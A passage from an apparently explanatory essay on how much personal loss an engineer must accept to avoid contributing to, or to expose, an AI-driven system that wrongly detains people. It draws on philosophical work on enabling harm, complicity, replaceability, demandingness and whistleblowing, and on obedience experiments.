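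For the engineer, the question is what protects an innocent person from detention, and who has a claim to that protection. If the law entitles every suspect to have a judge examine the evidence, and her system replaces the judge, she has helped remove a protection that belonged to the suspect. On Woollard's account that looks like doing harm, while on Barry's it is a bad case of enabling. If officials could already detain anyone they liked and her system only speeds up their choices, she is more like the arms seller.

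### What people say about the carts

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland ran three studies in 2014 to see whether people without philosophical training also recognise enabling as a separate category. For each study, they recruited 240 people from the United States through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, and nobody took part in more than one. Each person read a single story, with a man called John in Sue's place.

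Besides Push, Stay Back and Remove, they used a story called Interpose, in which John puts down a rock that stops the victim from getting out of the cart's way. Each story had a culpable version, in which John knows the victim will be hurt and could easily avoid it, and an innocent version, in which he does not know and could not be expected to. Thirty people read each of the eight versions.

In the first study, people chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second study added "enabling harm" to the choices. In the third, people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate the victim.

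| Story | John is | "Doing" (two choices) | "Enabling" (three choices) | Should compensate (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Culpable | 83% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push | Innocent | 57% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Interpose | Culpable | 60% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose | Innocent | 40% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove | Culpable | 63% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove | Innocent | 20% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Stay Back | Culpable | 10% | 20% | 4.27 |
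| Stay Back | Innocent | 7% | 17% | 2.63 |

When people had two answers to choose from, responses to Interpose and Remove fell between those to Push and Stay Back. When they had three, "enabling" was the most common answer for both Interpose and Remove, although in the culpable version of Remove only one more person chose it than chose "doing."

The compensation ratings bear more directly on the engineer. When John was culpable, people thought he should pay about as much for enabling harm as for doing it, and much more than for allowing it. When he was innocent, they judged enabling like allowing, and thought he should pay much more only if he had pushed the cart. Since John's knowledge mattered so much and the engineer has seen the test results, people would presumably judge her more like someone who does harm.

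These results call for caution, however. More than half of those who read about an innocent John pushing the cart said that he enabled the harm, although this is supposed to be the clearest case of doing harm. Some people may have chosen "enabling" partly because it sounded less accusing. The studies also concerned who should pay after an injury, which may differ from how much someone must lose to avoid causing one. The culpable John knew what would happen and could avoid it without losing much, whereas the engineer knows but could end her career by stopping. Neither version of John is in her position, so the ratings cannot show whether that loss would justify her in carrying on.

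### Taking part in what others do

The cart stories have one person on the hill, whereas a national AI program may have thousands of staff, most of whom never meet the people it harms. Theories of complicity deal with this situation. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, by Pauer-Studer, explains and criticises the account of the philosopher Christopher Kutz. He holds people accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". Their intention to do their part in something shared connects them to the result. If you buy cheese for a picnic and I buy wine, neither purchase is a picnic by itself, but we can both say that we are having a picnic because we each meant to contribute to it.

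Kutz gives two cases that could also arise in an AI laboratory. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it puts them in land mines as well as consumer goods. Kutz counts him as complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he is sceptical about its aims. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does university research funded by the Defense Department on a technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes no sense except as part of the larger project, and that she would not need the disclaimer unless she already felt implicated.

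Pauer-Studer objects that some people live comfortably with such a disclaimer, so its psychological strain cannot be what makes them complicit. Her own test does not depend on how a person feels. It asks whether her description of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution that defines it. A basketball player can commit a foul and still be a player, but he stops being one if he rejects the rules of basketball. By the same reasoning, an engineer cannot coherently describe her job as merely improving accuracy if the only thing she makes more accurate is a list of people to arrest.

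Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in their 2013 book. They say it requires a contribution that at least could help cause the wrong, so Miriam's intention alone would not be enough. They distinguish contributors from co-principals, whose actions are part of the wrong itself. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, applies this to surveillance. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harm, while consultants who install a biometric database so that a regime can track innocent people are co-principals. Training the system makes the engineer a contributor, but in her new post on the operating team she would be a co-principal, because she would be carrying out the detention plan.

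Several things affect how large a contribution is, including whether the wrong needed it, how close it came to the wrong and whether the person can undo it. The summary gives their measure of blame as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility here depends on how freely the person acted and what she knew. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but his responsibility is zero, so his blame is too. Someone who hates the purpose of a project can still be to blame, since the first part of the sum does not include purpose. An engineer who helps build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to fire her is complicit. The threat may partly excuse her, reducing her blame because she acts less freely, but Lepora and Goodin's formula does not determine whether losing her job would release her from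 the duty to stop.

Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin set a low threshold for complicity, but they do not think every complicit act is wrong. A soldier in a war-torn country once asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* describes their view that complicity can be the best choice in a bad situation, though the person still "has a case to answer". A member of staff who finds that she is complicit therefore needs a justification, and may have one.

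### One contribution among thousands

A member of a large staff may say that her part is too small to matter. She could mean that her share is small or that the harm would happen without it. These are different claims, because a small share can still be necessary. If a hundred people must each turn a key to open a prison gate, any one of them can keep it shut.

Barry illustrates an unnecessary share in a harm with ten people who dump waste into a river and fatally poison Sally, who lives downstream. Any five loads would have killed her, so no single load made the difference. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith holds that an individual must make a difference to be responsible for such a harm. Barry answers that we would scoff at a polluter who used this defence, because all ten could use it and nobody would owe Sally's family anything. He compares the polluters to a group in which eight out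 of ten people vote to hire a hitman, where all eight are responsible even though no single vote was necessary.

However, Barry accepts that the cost limit falls when a contribution is unnecessary. Suppose Susan, one of the ten, can save two other people only by dumping her waste. She may do it if Sally will die anyway, but not if Sally's death depends on her load, even if it takes ninety-nine other loads as well. The reason is again the idea of giving rise to cost, since in the first case Sally would be no better off without Susan's load.

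Barry is unsure whether Susan would be justified in dumping the waste if she would otherwise lose her job, but says that she might be and would still owe compensation. Avoiding a trip to the town dump would certainly not justify it. Anne Polkamp, another critic, thinks that reasons of this kind become too weak when thousands of people contribute, and doubts that joining a group that does wrong is itself wrong for each member. Barry replies that we could make every polluter pay, or use some force to stop each of them, without violating their rights, which would be hard to explain if none of them had done wrong.

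*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) goes further. It discusses people who build AI tools for attacking computer systems, and takes up Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility. Under this idea, everyone causally relevant to a bad outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. This default can be overridden, and it raises the practical question of whether toolmakers could foresee the outcome and had enough power to prevent it. The engineer can foresee the wrongful detentions. She probably cannot prevent them, but she can withhold her own work, which is all that abstaining requires.

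### Someone else would do the work

The other reason to think that a contribution hardly counts is that someone else would make it anyway. In George's case, a keener chemist will get the job at the weapons laboratory if George refuses. Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, also gives him strong personal reasons to accept. His health is poor and he can find little other work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. The older chemist who offers to get him the post does not much like chemical warfare either, but points out that refusing will not close the laboratory.

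The argument for accepting such a job is that refusing it does not protect anyone. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) measures what a job achieves by comparing the person who takes it with the one who would otherwise have had it. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. Similarly, an engineer at an oil company who causes no more emissions than her replacement would have makes nobody worse off, and if she donates her salary, she makes some people better off. MacAskill points to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else would have and used the money to save Jewish workers.

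Williams replies that this way of thinking leaves out each person's special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what other people do. By accepting, George would develop the weapons himself instead of leaving his rival to do it. Someone who only compares outcomes would treat this difference as a detail, but it is George's main reason to refuse.

MacAskill grants, at least for argument's sake, that George has a strong reason not to take the job. MacAskill asks which career an altruistic person has most reason to choose, not what anyone is obliged to do, and he excludes careers such as concentration camp guard. Other people might well be waiting to become guards, so the existence of a replacement cannot be enough to make a job acceptable. The person must also do some good by taking it. An engineer who stays for her salary and trains the system as well as anyone could has no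 such good to point to.

The effect of refusing is also harder to calculate than it looks. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that a replacement usually leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on. If George refuses and his rival leaves a different weapons laboratory to take the post, George's refusal may slow down that laboratory. Staff with security clearances and rare skills may be hard to replace quickly. And if twenty engineers object to a system but each stays because the other nineteen would do the work anyway, the twenty of them will finish it.

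Replacing one engineer with another can also change who suffers. The second engineer's system would make different mistakes and select different innocent people, so the first cannot say that everyone she harms would have suffered anyway. MacAskill compares such cases to turning a runaway trolley onto a track with fewer people on it. Taking the job can be the better choice if she would cause less harm than her replacement. Otherwise, he thinks only a much greater benefit elsewhere could make the job preferable.

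If Barry is right about giving rise to cost, a researcher who would be replaced need not sacrifice as much to abstain, because the victims would be no better off without her. But she must still be willing to sacrifice more to abstain than to rescue someone. If Jill shoots Bob a moment before Andy's bullet would have hit him, she has still harmed him, and Andy's shot does not excuse her.

### Three jobs in the same program

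Three people in the engineer's program could therefore face different limits, even if they know equally well that it will detain innocent people. The engineer, who trains the system, has the highest limit. She knowingly gives officials a means of harm that they did not have before, and they have no use for her work apart from the detentions. If they usually check each name before acting, she enables the harm they do. If arrest orders follow automatically from the system's output, the sequence from her work to the arrests seems unbroken, and she comes closer to doing harm.

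Her contribution is also hard to take back. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* makes this point about Mikhail Kalashnikov. One army used his 1946 rifle design in a war of national liberation, and others later used it to kill peaceful civilians. Others may have copied the design without his company's help. A trained system is also easy to copy, and officials can keep using it after the engineer resigns. She should be willing to lose her job, and probably more, rather than train it.

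A colleague who keeps the program's computers running is further from the harm. The same machines may also serve translators and weather forecasters, and plenty of people could maintain them. He resembles the postman in Lepora and Goodin's example, who delivered death sentences along with ordinary letters in Nazi Germany. Kutz would still count him as complicit once he has good reason to believe that the detention system runs on his machines. But because his work is general and he is easy to replace, a loss such as long unemployment might release him from the duty to leave, though mere inconvenience would not. He would have to accept a greater loss if he redesigned the machines for the detention system, or if it came to use nearly all of them.

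Safety testing is the hardest of the three to classify, because it can both reduce the harm and make it possible. Suppose a tester finds errors, the trainers fix some of them, and the officials would have used the system with or without her work. Then fewer innocent people go to prison because of her work. Her work adds no harm, and her position resembles Lepora's when the soldier asked for advice. She may have to justify taking part, but she has a good justification.

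The case is different if the program cannot use the system until the tester has approved it. The requirement for her approval is then like the rock in Remove, and by approving the system she lets through whatever errors remain. The detentions a system prevents could still justify honestly approving it if it meets a reasonable standard, but the engineer's system does not. If the tester signs anyway to protect her job, she removes a check that exists for the suspects' benefit. If the suspects are legally entitled to that check, she is in the position of Bob driving off in Victor's car, and she must be prepared to lose her job rather than sign.

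## Which personal costs count, and how heavily

A tester who loses her job for refusing to sign might find a similar post within a week, or might never work in her field again. Comparing such different losses with a cost limit requires some way of measuring them. The personal cost of a duty is how much worse off a person, or someone close to her, ends up because she fulfills it. This definition leaves open what baseline to use for "worse off", and whether a loss still counts if it is only a risk, if a wrongdoer inflicts it, or if it consists mainly of fear.

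### Pay for wrongful work

Suppose the engineer earns £90,000 a year in the program and could earn £60,000 elsewhere. If she resigns, her income falls by £30,000, but the state pays her that extra money for work that helps lock up innocent people.

Philosophers rarely call a duty too demanding because it denies someone a benefit they could get only by doing wrong. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, remarks that hardly anyone would call a moral theory too demanding because it forbids killing someone for their liver, even when the would-be killer will die without a new one. White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, gives the example of someone whose best way out of a miserable situation is to accuse an innocent person of a crime. Refusing may leave her much worse off, but that does not seem to be a serious objection to the rule against false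 accusations.

White, like Kagan, finds it puzzling that such a loss should not count here when it can count against a duty to help. Part of the explanation may be that nobody has a claim to what she can get only by wronging someone. Counting wages for wrongful work would also, strangely, let an agency release its staff from the duty to stop by paying them more. The engineer would have to resign at £90,000 but could stay at £300,000.

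A better baseline is what she could have had by acceptable means, so the £30,000 does not count. But suppose the agency also cancels her clearance and warns other employers about her, so that she can earn only £25,000. She then earns £35,000 a year less than honest work would have paid, and that loss counts. The same baseline applies if she exposes the program. She can cite the blacklisting in defense of her silence, but not the salary she would lose when the program closed.

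Losses to her family count too, perhaps differently. Hurka notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some people think a parent has a duty to save her own child rather than two strangers, so saving the strangers would be wrong rather than heroic. The engineer may choose to give up her own salary, but if her son needs medical treatment that only her employer's insurance covers, she may not be free to give up his coverage.

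White himself concludes, more radically, that the cost to the person who obeys is a "red herring". In his view, if utilitarianism asks too much, that is because it holds each person responsible for too much. The engineer would then object to a duty to expose the detentions because it makes her answerable for what officials do, whatever she stood to lose. But the size of her loss has to matter somewhere, because if reporting took one afternoon and carried no risk, few people would let her off just because the detentions were someone else's responsibility.

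### Missed gains, losses and risks

If the engineer declines the post on the operating team, she might miss a £20,000 raise. If she reports the test results, the agency might demote her and cut her pay by the same amount. Hurka treats both as possible costs, though most people would mind the cut more.

A good reason to give the pay cut more weight is that people make commitments based on what they already have. The engineer may have signed a lease or promised to support a parent. But this reason depends on her commitments, not on whether the loss is called a cut or a missed gain. If the agency renamed a fifth of every salary a "loyalty bonus", withholding it would be a missed gain on paper but would hurt staff just as much.

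Hurka describes a view on which limits on a person's freedom to choose the main course of her life also count as costs. If two careers would be equally good for her, she may be permitted to choose the one that does slightly less good for others. If the state drives an engineer out of her profession, she loses some of that freedom, even when her new job pays as well.

Dismissal is often certain, while prison is usually only a risk, so a researcher needs a way to compare certain losses with uncertain ones. Suppose that reporting to the oversight committee carries a one-in-fifty chance of a ten-year sentence. The simplest method multiplies the loss by its probability, which makes the risk equivalent to a certain sentence of about ten weeks. But if the weight of a loss grows faster than its size, as Hurka suggests it might, this method understates the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the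 weight of a sentence is the square of its length in years. A ten-year sentence then has a weight of 100, and a one-in-fifty chance of it has a weight of 2. A certain sentence of about seventeen months (√2 years) has the same weight.

Small risks of terrible losses should therefore count for more than their probability multiplied by their severity, but they don't automatically release people from a duty. Even if nobody ever has to accept being tortured to death, people may still have to accept some chance of dying horribly. Driving an injured stranger to hospital carries such a chance, and people still have to do it.

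A researcher may misjudge the risk of reporting. For example, a statute may fully protect reports to the committee, but her managers have told her otherwise and she has no safe way to check. Reporting would not harm her, so judged by the facts she still has a duty to report. Her mistake gives her an excuse for not reporting, and a good one if the mistake was reasonable.

### When the wrongdoer sets the price

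Much of what the engineer could lose by speaking out would come from wrongful retaliation. It may seem that such losses should not count, because if they did, the officials who run the detentions could threaten harsher punishments and so release their staff from the duty to expose them.

However, wrongdoers can end other people's duties in many ways. A man who ties up a lifeguard ends her duty to swim out, and he is then responsible if the swimmer drowns. Likewise, an official who terrifies the engineer into silence takes on responsibility for the detentions that her report would have prevented. The injustice of a five-year prison sentence doesn't make it any less of a burden on her.

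The agency's threat of punishment can release the researcher from her duty even though its offer of a higher salary cannot, because the punishment would take away liberty or a livelihood that is hers by right, whereas she has no claim to the higher salary.

Retaliation against a researcher should count at its actual size, like any other loss, even though it is unjust. Liam Murphy's "co-operative" view of the duty to do good, which Hurka discusses, might seem to support the claim that she need not accept unjust losses at all. Murphy thinks people need do only what would be their share if everyone did their duty, because other people's failures should not make one's own duty more onerous. If the officials did their duty, nobody would retaliate. But Hurka also reports an objection from Victor Tadros that supports counting retaliation in full. Suppose two people could save a third person's life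 for $20, and one of them refuses to pay his $10. It seems that the other must pay the full $20, even though half of that falls on her only because he behaved badly. Retaliation counts for less if a court would reliably restore the researcher's job and back pay, since she would then lose them only for a time.

### Earlier sacrifices and earlier failures

Past sacrifices may weaken the case for requiring further large ones, and Hurka thinks past failures may strengthen it. He imagines someone who could often have helped others at little loss to herself and wrongly never did. If people normally have to help only when the benefit to others is more than ten times their own loss, she might now have to help when the benefit is only nine times her loss. He compares her to people who retire after working mostly for themselves and feel they should give something back. On this view, a colleague who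 kept quiet about three earlier abuses to protect his career would have to risk more over the detentions than the engineer.

Hurka sets a limit here as well. However little someone has given up before, she need not die to save two strangers.

He proposes these adjustments for duties to help, and they fit duties not to harm much less well. An official who has turned down nine bribes is still not permitted to take the tenth. Similarly, each task the engineer refuses would have added to the harm she does, so her earlier refusals do little to justify accepting the next one.

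When a researcher tries repeatedly to expose one wrong, her losses can grow while the harm at stake stays the same. Suppose she tells her manager and receives a bad appraisal, then tells the inspector and loses her promotion. Going to the oversight committee might end her career. If her earlier losses count, she may reach the limit of what she is required to sacrifice before she goes to the committee, although a colleague who has so far said nothing would still have to go.

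### Whether she could see it coming

Carbonell argues in *Differential Demands* that even common-sense morality requires much more of some people than of others, depending on their circumstances, resources, relationships, psychological constitution and knowledge, and on whether other people do their part. Some people face what she calls a "sacrifice hazard", a situation in which morality requires a huge sacrifice they did not foresee.

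The engineer is in a sacrifice hazard if she joined the agency to build translation software, was moved to the detention system and then opened a file of test results. A colleague who never opened the file faces no demand for sacrifice, though he may be no better or worse a person. Bad luck of this kind does not cancel the duty, just as a passer-by who happens to come across a drowning child still has a duty to help.

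A researcher might have to bear more if she had known the risks in advance. York describes a village where people agree to take turns keeping watch at night. Whoever is on duty must blow a horn if attackers come, even though the sound will draw them towards her. If they come, she cannot object that the duty is too demanding, even if she will die, because she accepted that risk, has slept safely while others took it, and has the whole village depending on her.

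Like the guard, the engineer who knowingly joined a detention program foresaw the danger, but foreseeing a loss doesn't mean agreeing to bear it. Someone who walks home through a rough district can foresee a robbery without agreeing to hand over her wallet. Staff of secret programs have usually promised to keep quiet, which is nearly the opposite of what the guard promised. The safety tester is more like the guard, because the agency pays her to raise the alarm and other people rely on her to do it, so she should have to risk more than the engineer to report what she finds.

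Foresight matters more for abstaining than for exposing wrongdoing. An engineer who knew the program's purpose could have turned down the job, giving up only a gain she had no claim to. If she took the job, moved house for it and let her other skills lapse, she has less reason to complain about what she loses by leaving. This assumes that she had a real choice. York supposes that villagers who do not want to keep watch can move to a nearby village, though a less safe one. A conscript has no such alternative, and neither does someone who must leave the country if she loses her job.

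### Fear and effort

Speaking out might be much harder for a timid engineer than for a naturally calm one, even if both face the same punishment. In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell argues that a duty is demanding because of this kind of difficulty. He measures a burden by the willpower an act takes, not by the welfare lost as a result.

Chappell compares two people who could each save many lives by giving away the same part of their savings. One has never considered doing this and would have to set up the donation. The other arranged the transfer while sleepwalking, dreamed about it and woke up half used to the idea, so she only has to refrain from cancelling it. They would lose the same amount of money, but Chappell thinks a moral requirement to give would be more demanding for the one who has to act. He also mentions a lazy person who knows that exercise will make her feel better, even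 while she is doing it. She would lose nothing overall by exercising, but she still finds it hard.

Chappell then sets a ceiling on the effort that morality can require. An act is permissible if no alternative would do more good without taking more willpower than the ceiling, or than the act itself if the act exceeds the ceiling. People who choose to go beyond the ceiling therefore may not spend their effort on one act when another would do more good for the same willpower or less.

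This explains why exposing wrongdoing often seems more demanding for the engineer than abstaining. Declining a post may take one short email, while a report takes weeks of planning and nerve. But the explanation doesn't support the asymmetry. Chappell sets the same kind of ceiling for everything, as a consequentialist would, and says the difference between doing and allowing matters only because people usually find it easier to refrain than to act. If the engineer found it harder to refuse her manager face to face than to fill in an anonymous form, refusing would be the heavier demand on Chappell's account.

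Measuring burdens only by effort can also require braver people to accept greater losses. If the calm engineer could send the documents without much struggle, she might have to accept ten years in prison that the timid one could avoid. Chappell allows that effort and loss could both count, but prefers to leave loss out, partly because it is unclear how to balance the two. That makes the theory simpler, but it ignores a serious loss for someone who faces prison.

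Not every kind of difficulty lightens a duty. Chappell does not want vicious people to get away with doing little because they would need great willpower to care about anyone else, so he raises the ceiling on required effort for people whose concern for others is inadequate. If a colleague finds it hard to report the detentions because he despises the people detained, his duty is no lighter. Someone who keeps quiet out of a sincere but mistaken belief about loyalty may have an excuse, but in Chappell's view a false moral belief does not make a wrong act permissible.

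White opposes a related idea, that duties should reflect what people can ordinarily bring themselves to do. People's motivation often depends on what they already think their duties are, so it cannot settle what those duties are. Motivation also depends on upbringing, culture and institutions, which may deserve criticism. And if duties never went beyond ordinary motivation, people could hardly ever fail morally on a large scale, except through ignorance. White points out that people can do wrong by following directives even when they find it very hard to refuse.

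It helps to separate the distress an act would cause from the reluctance to begin it. Months of panic attacks during an investigation would harm the engineer as an illness would, so they count among her losses. Her dread of the first conversation with the inspector may be just as intense, but it will be over in an hour. That dread can make her silence easier to forgive, but it doesn't make it permissible.

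### An experiment in which refusing was nearly free

An experiment published by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange in 2012 shows how far people's conduct can fall short when they have almost nothing material to lose. According to *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), an experimenter told Dutch university students about a pilot study of sensory deprivation that had caused panic and hallucinations. He then asked each student to write a testimonial to attract fellow students to the research, calling the experience "exciting" and "incredible" and leaving out the harmful effects.

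The students could write the testimonial, refuse, or report the researcher. To report, they could tick a box on a form at the ethics committee's mailbox in the laboratory, saying that the research broke ethical norms. The researchers recruited 160 people and excluded 11 who had become suspicious, leaving 149. They also described the situation to 138 other people and asked what they would do.

| Response | What 149 students did | What 138 others predicted for themselves |
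|---|---|---|
| Wrote the testimonial | 77% | 4% |
| Refused | 14% | About 32% |
| Reported to the ethics committee | 9% | 64.5% |

The researchers found no significant differences in personality or background between the students who complied, refused and reported. Fischer and Gollwitzer think the wish to look good is especially likely to distort answers to imagined scenarios, since people can easily tell what the question is about and a noble answer has no consequences for them. An engineer who is sure she would speak up should therefore not put much trust in that feeling, and neither should colleagues trust their own certainty when they condemn her for keeping quiet.

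In *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo later used a similar procedure with 600 students at the University of Palermo. This version had no mailbox, so it tests only the finding about refusal. The experimenter paid each student four euros before making his request, and the consent form said they could withdraw without losing money. When students faced him alone, 21% refused, while 86% of those who only read about the situation said they would refuse.

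Participants were much more likely to refuse when others refused with them. When two other students, who were secretly working with the researchers, objected and refused, 76% of the real participants refused as well. Just hearing that the previous student had refused raised the figure to 26%, which was not a statistically significant change. The two objectors did not change what anyone stood to lose, but they presumably made refusing less awkward. On Chappell's account, an engineer whose colleagues refuse with her would have less of a burden to complain about than one who refuses alone.

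Other experiments found more resistance. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), an experimenter told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing a task. Only 30% followed the orders, and most refused at some point. Fischer and Gollwitzer also cite a 1991 study in which an experimenter asked 295 students to fake data, and 31.5% later called the request objectionable on a questionnaire.

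The reporting rate was higher even in an economic game in which reporting did cost money. Participants had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law, although doing so would reduce their own earnings and bring the public no benefit. A third said yes, compared with the 9% who used the mailbox. The studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but the size of the material loss clearly does not fully explain whether people report.

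These figures don't show how much a person must give up. If people were released from a duty whenever most of them found it hard, the 77% who wrote the testimonial might have done nothing wrong, although they had agreed to lure fellow students into danger. The Palermo study also gives a reason not to assume that fear held people back. Some students may have thought they were helping a friendly researcher. If so, they failed to see the wrong, which is at most an excuse.

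### Release, excuse and threats to life

A loss releases someone from a duty only if it is large enough compared with the harm, after measuring it from the right baseline and adjusting for risk. For the engineer, lasting unemployment, prison and serious illness are the right kind of loss, though they may not be large enough. Losing the extra pay for wrongful work doesn't count. Ordinary fear, social pressure and honest mistakes about the danger normally excuse a failure to do one's duty without making it permissible. Anyone who accepts Chappell's account will disagree about fear, because he thinks great difficulty can make an act permissible.

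What a researcher owes after keeping quiet depends on why she did so. If the threat of prison released her from the duty to report, she has nothing to apologise for. If she kept quiet because she panicked, she ought to try again when she has calmed down.

A credible death threat releases almost anyone from the duty to expose, as Woollard's limit on rescue and Bellaby's limit on reporting both imply. The exception is York's guard, who must blow the horn even if she will die. York concludes that no fixed amount of loss is always too much to ask, because how much can be asked depends on the reasons for bearing it. A safety tester who took a dangerous job after agreeing to warn people might be in the guard's position, but few jobs come with such an agreement.

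How much a researcher must bear rather than take part depends on what the work does to other people. If the system chose people for execution and acted on its choices automatically, training it would come close to killing them. Most defenders of a strict duty not to kill would then say that the engineer must refuse even if she would be killed for it. If she gave in, the threat would excuse her, perhaps completely, but it would not make the work permissible. If the system would wrongly hold three people for a night, a threat to her life would make the work permissible, because her death would be so much worse than what they would suffer. Imprisoning thousands of people for years is much closer to the execution case, and if her work were necessary for that, a threat to her life would probably excuse her without making the work permissible.

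A threat against her child is harder to judge, because she may have a duty to protect him and not only a permission. That strengthens her case for keeping quiet, but it does not obviously allow her to help kill other people's children to save her own.

The threat releases her from her duties, or excuses her for not meeting them, only while it lasts. If she and her family reach a country where the agency cannot harm them, she can no longer cite the threat as a reason to keep working on the system from abroad, or to keep quiet if a report could still help the people in detention.

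## Exposing wrongdoing as a duty to rescue

The rescue position is the standard view of whistleblowing. It compares an employee who learns of a serious wrong to the passer-by at the pond, so the lower limit, *R*(*h*), applies to what she can be required to lose by speaking out. Davis objects that employees are seldom bystanders to their employers' wrongs. But the rescue position still fits a colleague who happens to discover a wrong he had no part in.

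### When engineers may speak and when they must

DeGeorge worked out the view for engineers who learn that their company's product is dangerous. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb. An engineer may go public with her concerns if three conditions hold:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. She has told her superiors about her concerns.
3. If they did nothing, she has tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

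She must go public if two further conditions also hold:

4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

DeGeorge dealt with the engineer's own losses separately from this list, in his remark about a duty to prevent great harm to many others even at considerable expense. In the passage that Bellaby quotes, he pairs that duty with one to prevent harm at little expense, and cautiously endorses the pair as "not implausible". He leaves out the cases in between, such as a grave harm to three people. This most naturally means that the duty can require more sacrifice as the harm grows, but he doesn't say how much more, or whether "considerable" could include prison.

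A later restatement of the conditions includes the engineer's own losses. In TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from an engineering ethics course, she has to use internal procedures only as far as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable, and going public must be likely to prevent the harm "at reasonable cost". This improves on the original third condition, which let a company make it impermissible for anyone to go public by making complaints to the board too dangerous to attempt.

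*Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes a 2005 textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who hold that whistleblowing is obligatory whenever it is permissible. Engineers' professional codes seem to support them, since the code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers puts the public's safety first, above loyalty to the employer. But that ranking only covers conflicts between the public's interests and the employer's, not how much of her own life an engineer must give up for the public. The rescue view explains why whistleblowing can be permissible without being obligatory.

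Jeff Morris's case shows how much DeGeorge's conditions can require of a whistleblower. Morris worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, whose financial planners knowingly gave harmful advice to elderly and vulnerable customers. Novakovic (2023) recounts in *Corporate whistleblowing* that he spent five years pressing the bank and the financial regulator to act before he went to the media in 2013. The bank then fired planners involved in the misconduct, and his story led to a royal commission, a public inquiry with wide powers. But the bank also fired Morris. His family left him because of the financial strain, doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder, and he endured surveillance and harassment.

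Morris clearly met the first three conditions, so he was free to speak, but it is less clear that he had to. Two institutions had ignored him for five years, so he could hardly have had strong evidence that a newspaper article would succeed. The delay also matters because an earlier article might have spared anyone who took the planners' advice during those years.

### Bellaby's test for secret agencies

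DeGeorge had companies in mind. Bellaby applies the rescue view to secret state agencies and adds a reason that doesn't apply to companies. An intelligence agency may deceive people and invade their privacy only because it protects the political community. If it unjustifiably harms the people it should protect, it loses the justification for its powers, and staff who know about the harm have a specific duty to reveal it. The duty covers only harm that the agency's own activities cause, not every harm its staff know about.

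The next step is to ask whether disclosure would do more good than harm. This means weighing the damage it could do, such as danger to officers in the field, and the benefits of continued secrecy, such as cooperation with foreign services, against the harm the agency is doing and the benefits of revealing it. Bellaby adopts the philosopher Kevin Macnish's idea that only benefits connected with protecting people can count in favour of secrecy, while even side effects of the agency's wrongdoing can count against it. A minister's wish to avoid embarrassment therefore does not count in favour of secrecy.

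If disclosure passes that test, somebody should speak, but how strong each person's duty is depends first on rank. Senior people can see more of what the agency does, have more resources to check it and have accepted responsibility for those below them. A junior employee sees only a small part, so others can expect less of her. In the engineer's program, managers who have read her test results would have a stronger duty to report them than she does.

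The risk of retaliation then counts against the duty. Bellaby cites two surveys of whistleblowers, from 1989 and 1999. In each, 69% said they had lost their jobs or had to retire, and in the later one 84% reported anxiety or depression. Such surveys reach people whose cases became serious enough for researchers to find, so they probably overstate the danger of a quiet report that a manager deals with the same week.

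Finally, Bellaby compares the expected retaliation with the harm. Retaliation that is too great turns the obligation into a mere right, but extreme harm restores it. The comparisons that he draws lead to these results:

| What the whistleblower would lose | What the agency is doing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a job | Harming a target's body or mind | She must speak |
| Money or a job | Tolerating a colleague's incompetence or a local waste of funds | She may speak |
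| Life, liberty or autonomy | Doing a similar harm to one person | She may speak |
| Life, liberty or autonomy | Doing a greater harm to someone, or a lesser harm to many | She must speak |

The last row is very demanding. If any greater harm is enough to restore the obligation, the engineer would have to accept five years in prison to spare one stranger six years. That would give her own liberty no extra weight, and the limit on what she must sacrifice to expose wrongdoing would approach the one consequentialists accept. Bellaby gives no ratio, though he lets something like a threat to life remove the obligation even when the harm is severe. Most defenders of the rescue view would want the harm to be many times greater than her loss before she had to go to prison. They could accept the order of his steps and still reject his threshold.

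Bellaby applies the test to the torture of prisoners by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) after 2001, which a Senate committee later described in detail. Interrogators and guards had a duty to speak because they had first-hand knowledge. Fear for their safety at a foreign site could suspend that duty until they were safe. Officials at headquarters had a stronger duty, because they had ordered interrogators to continue even when staff on site reported that prisoners were cooperating. Bellaby accepts that these officials would have faced serious consequences, but he thinks the harm was so great that they still had to speak. Senior politicians, who knew by July 2003 that the CIA was using waterboarding, could have investigated with little risk to themselves.

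The CIA case shows a practical weakness in assigning the greatest duty to senior people. They may have designed the harmful policy themselves, as the CIA's managers had, which makes them the least likely to report it. The junior staff who usually blow the whistle have less power and, on this test, a weaker duty.

### Why the law rarely requires it

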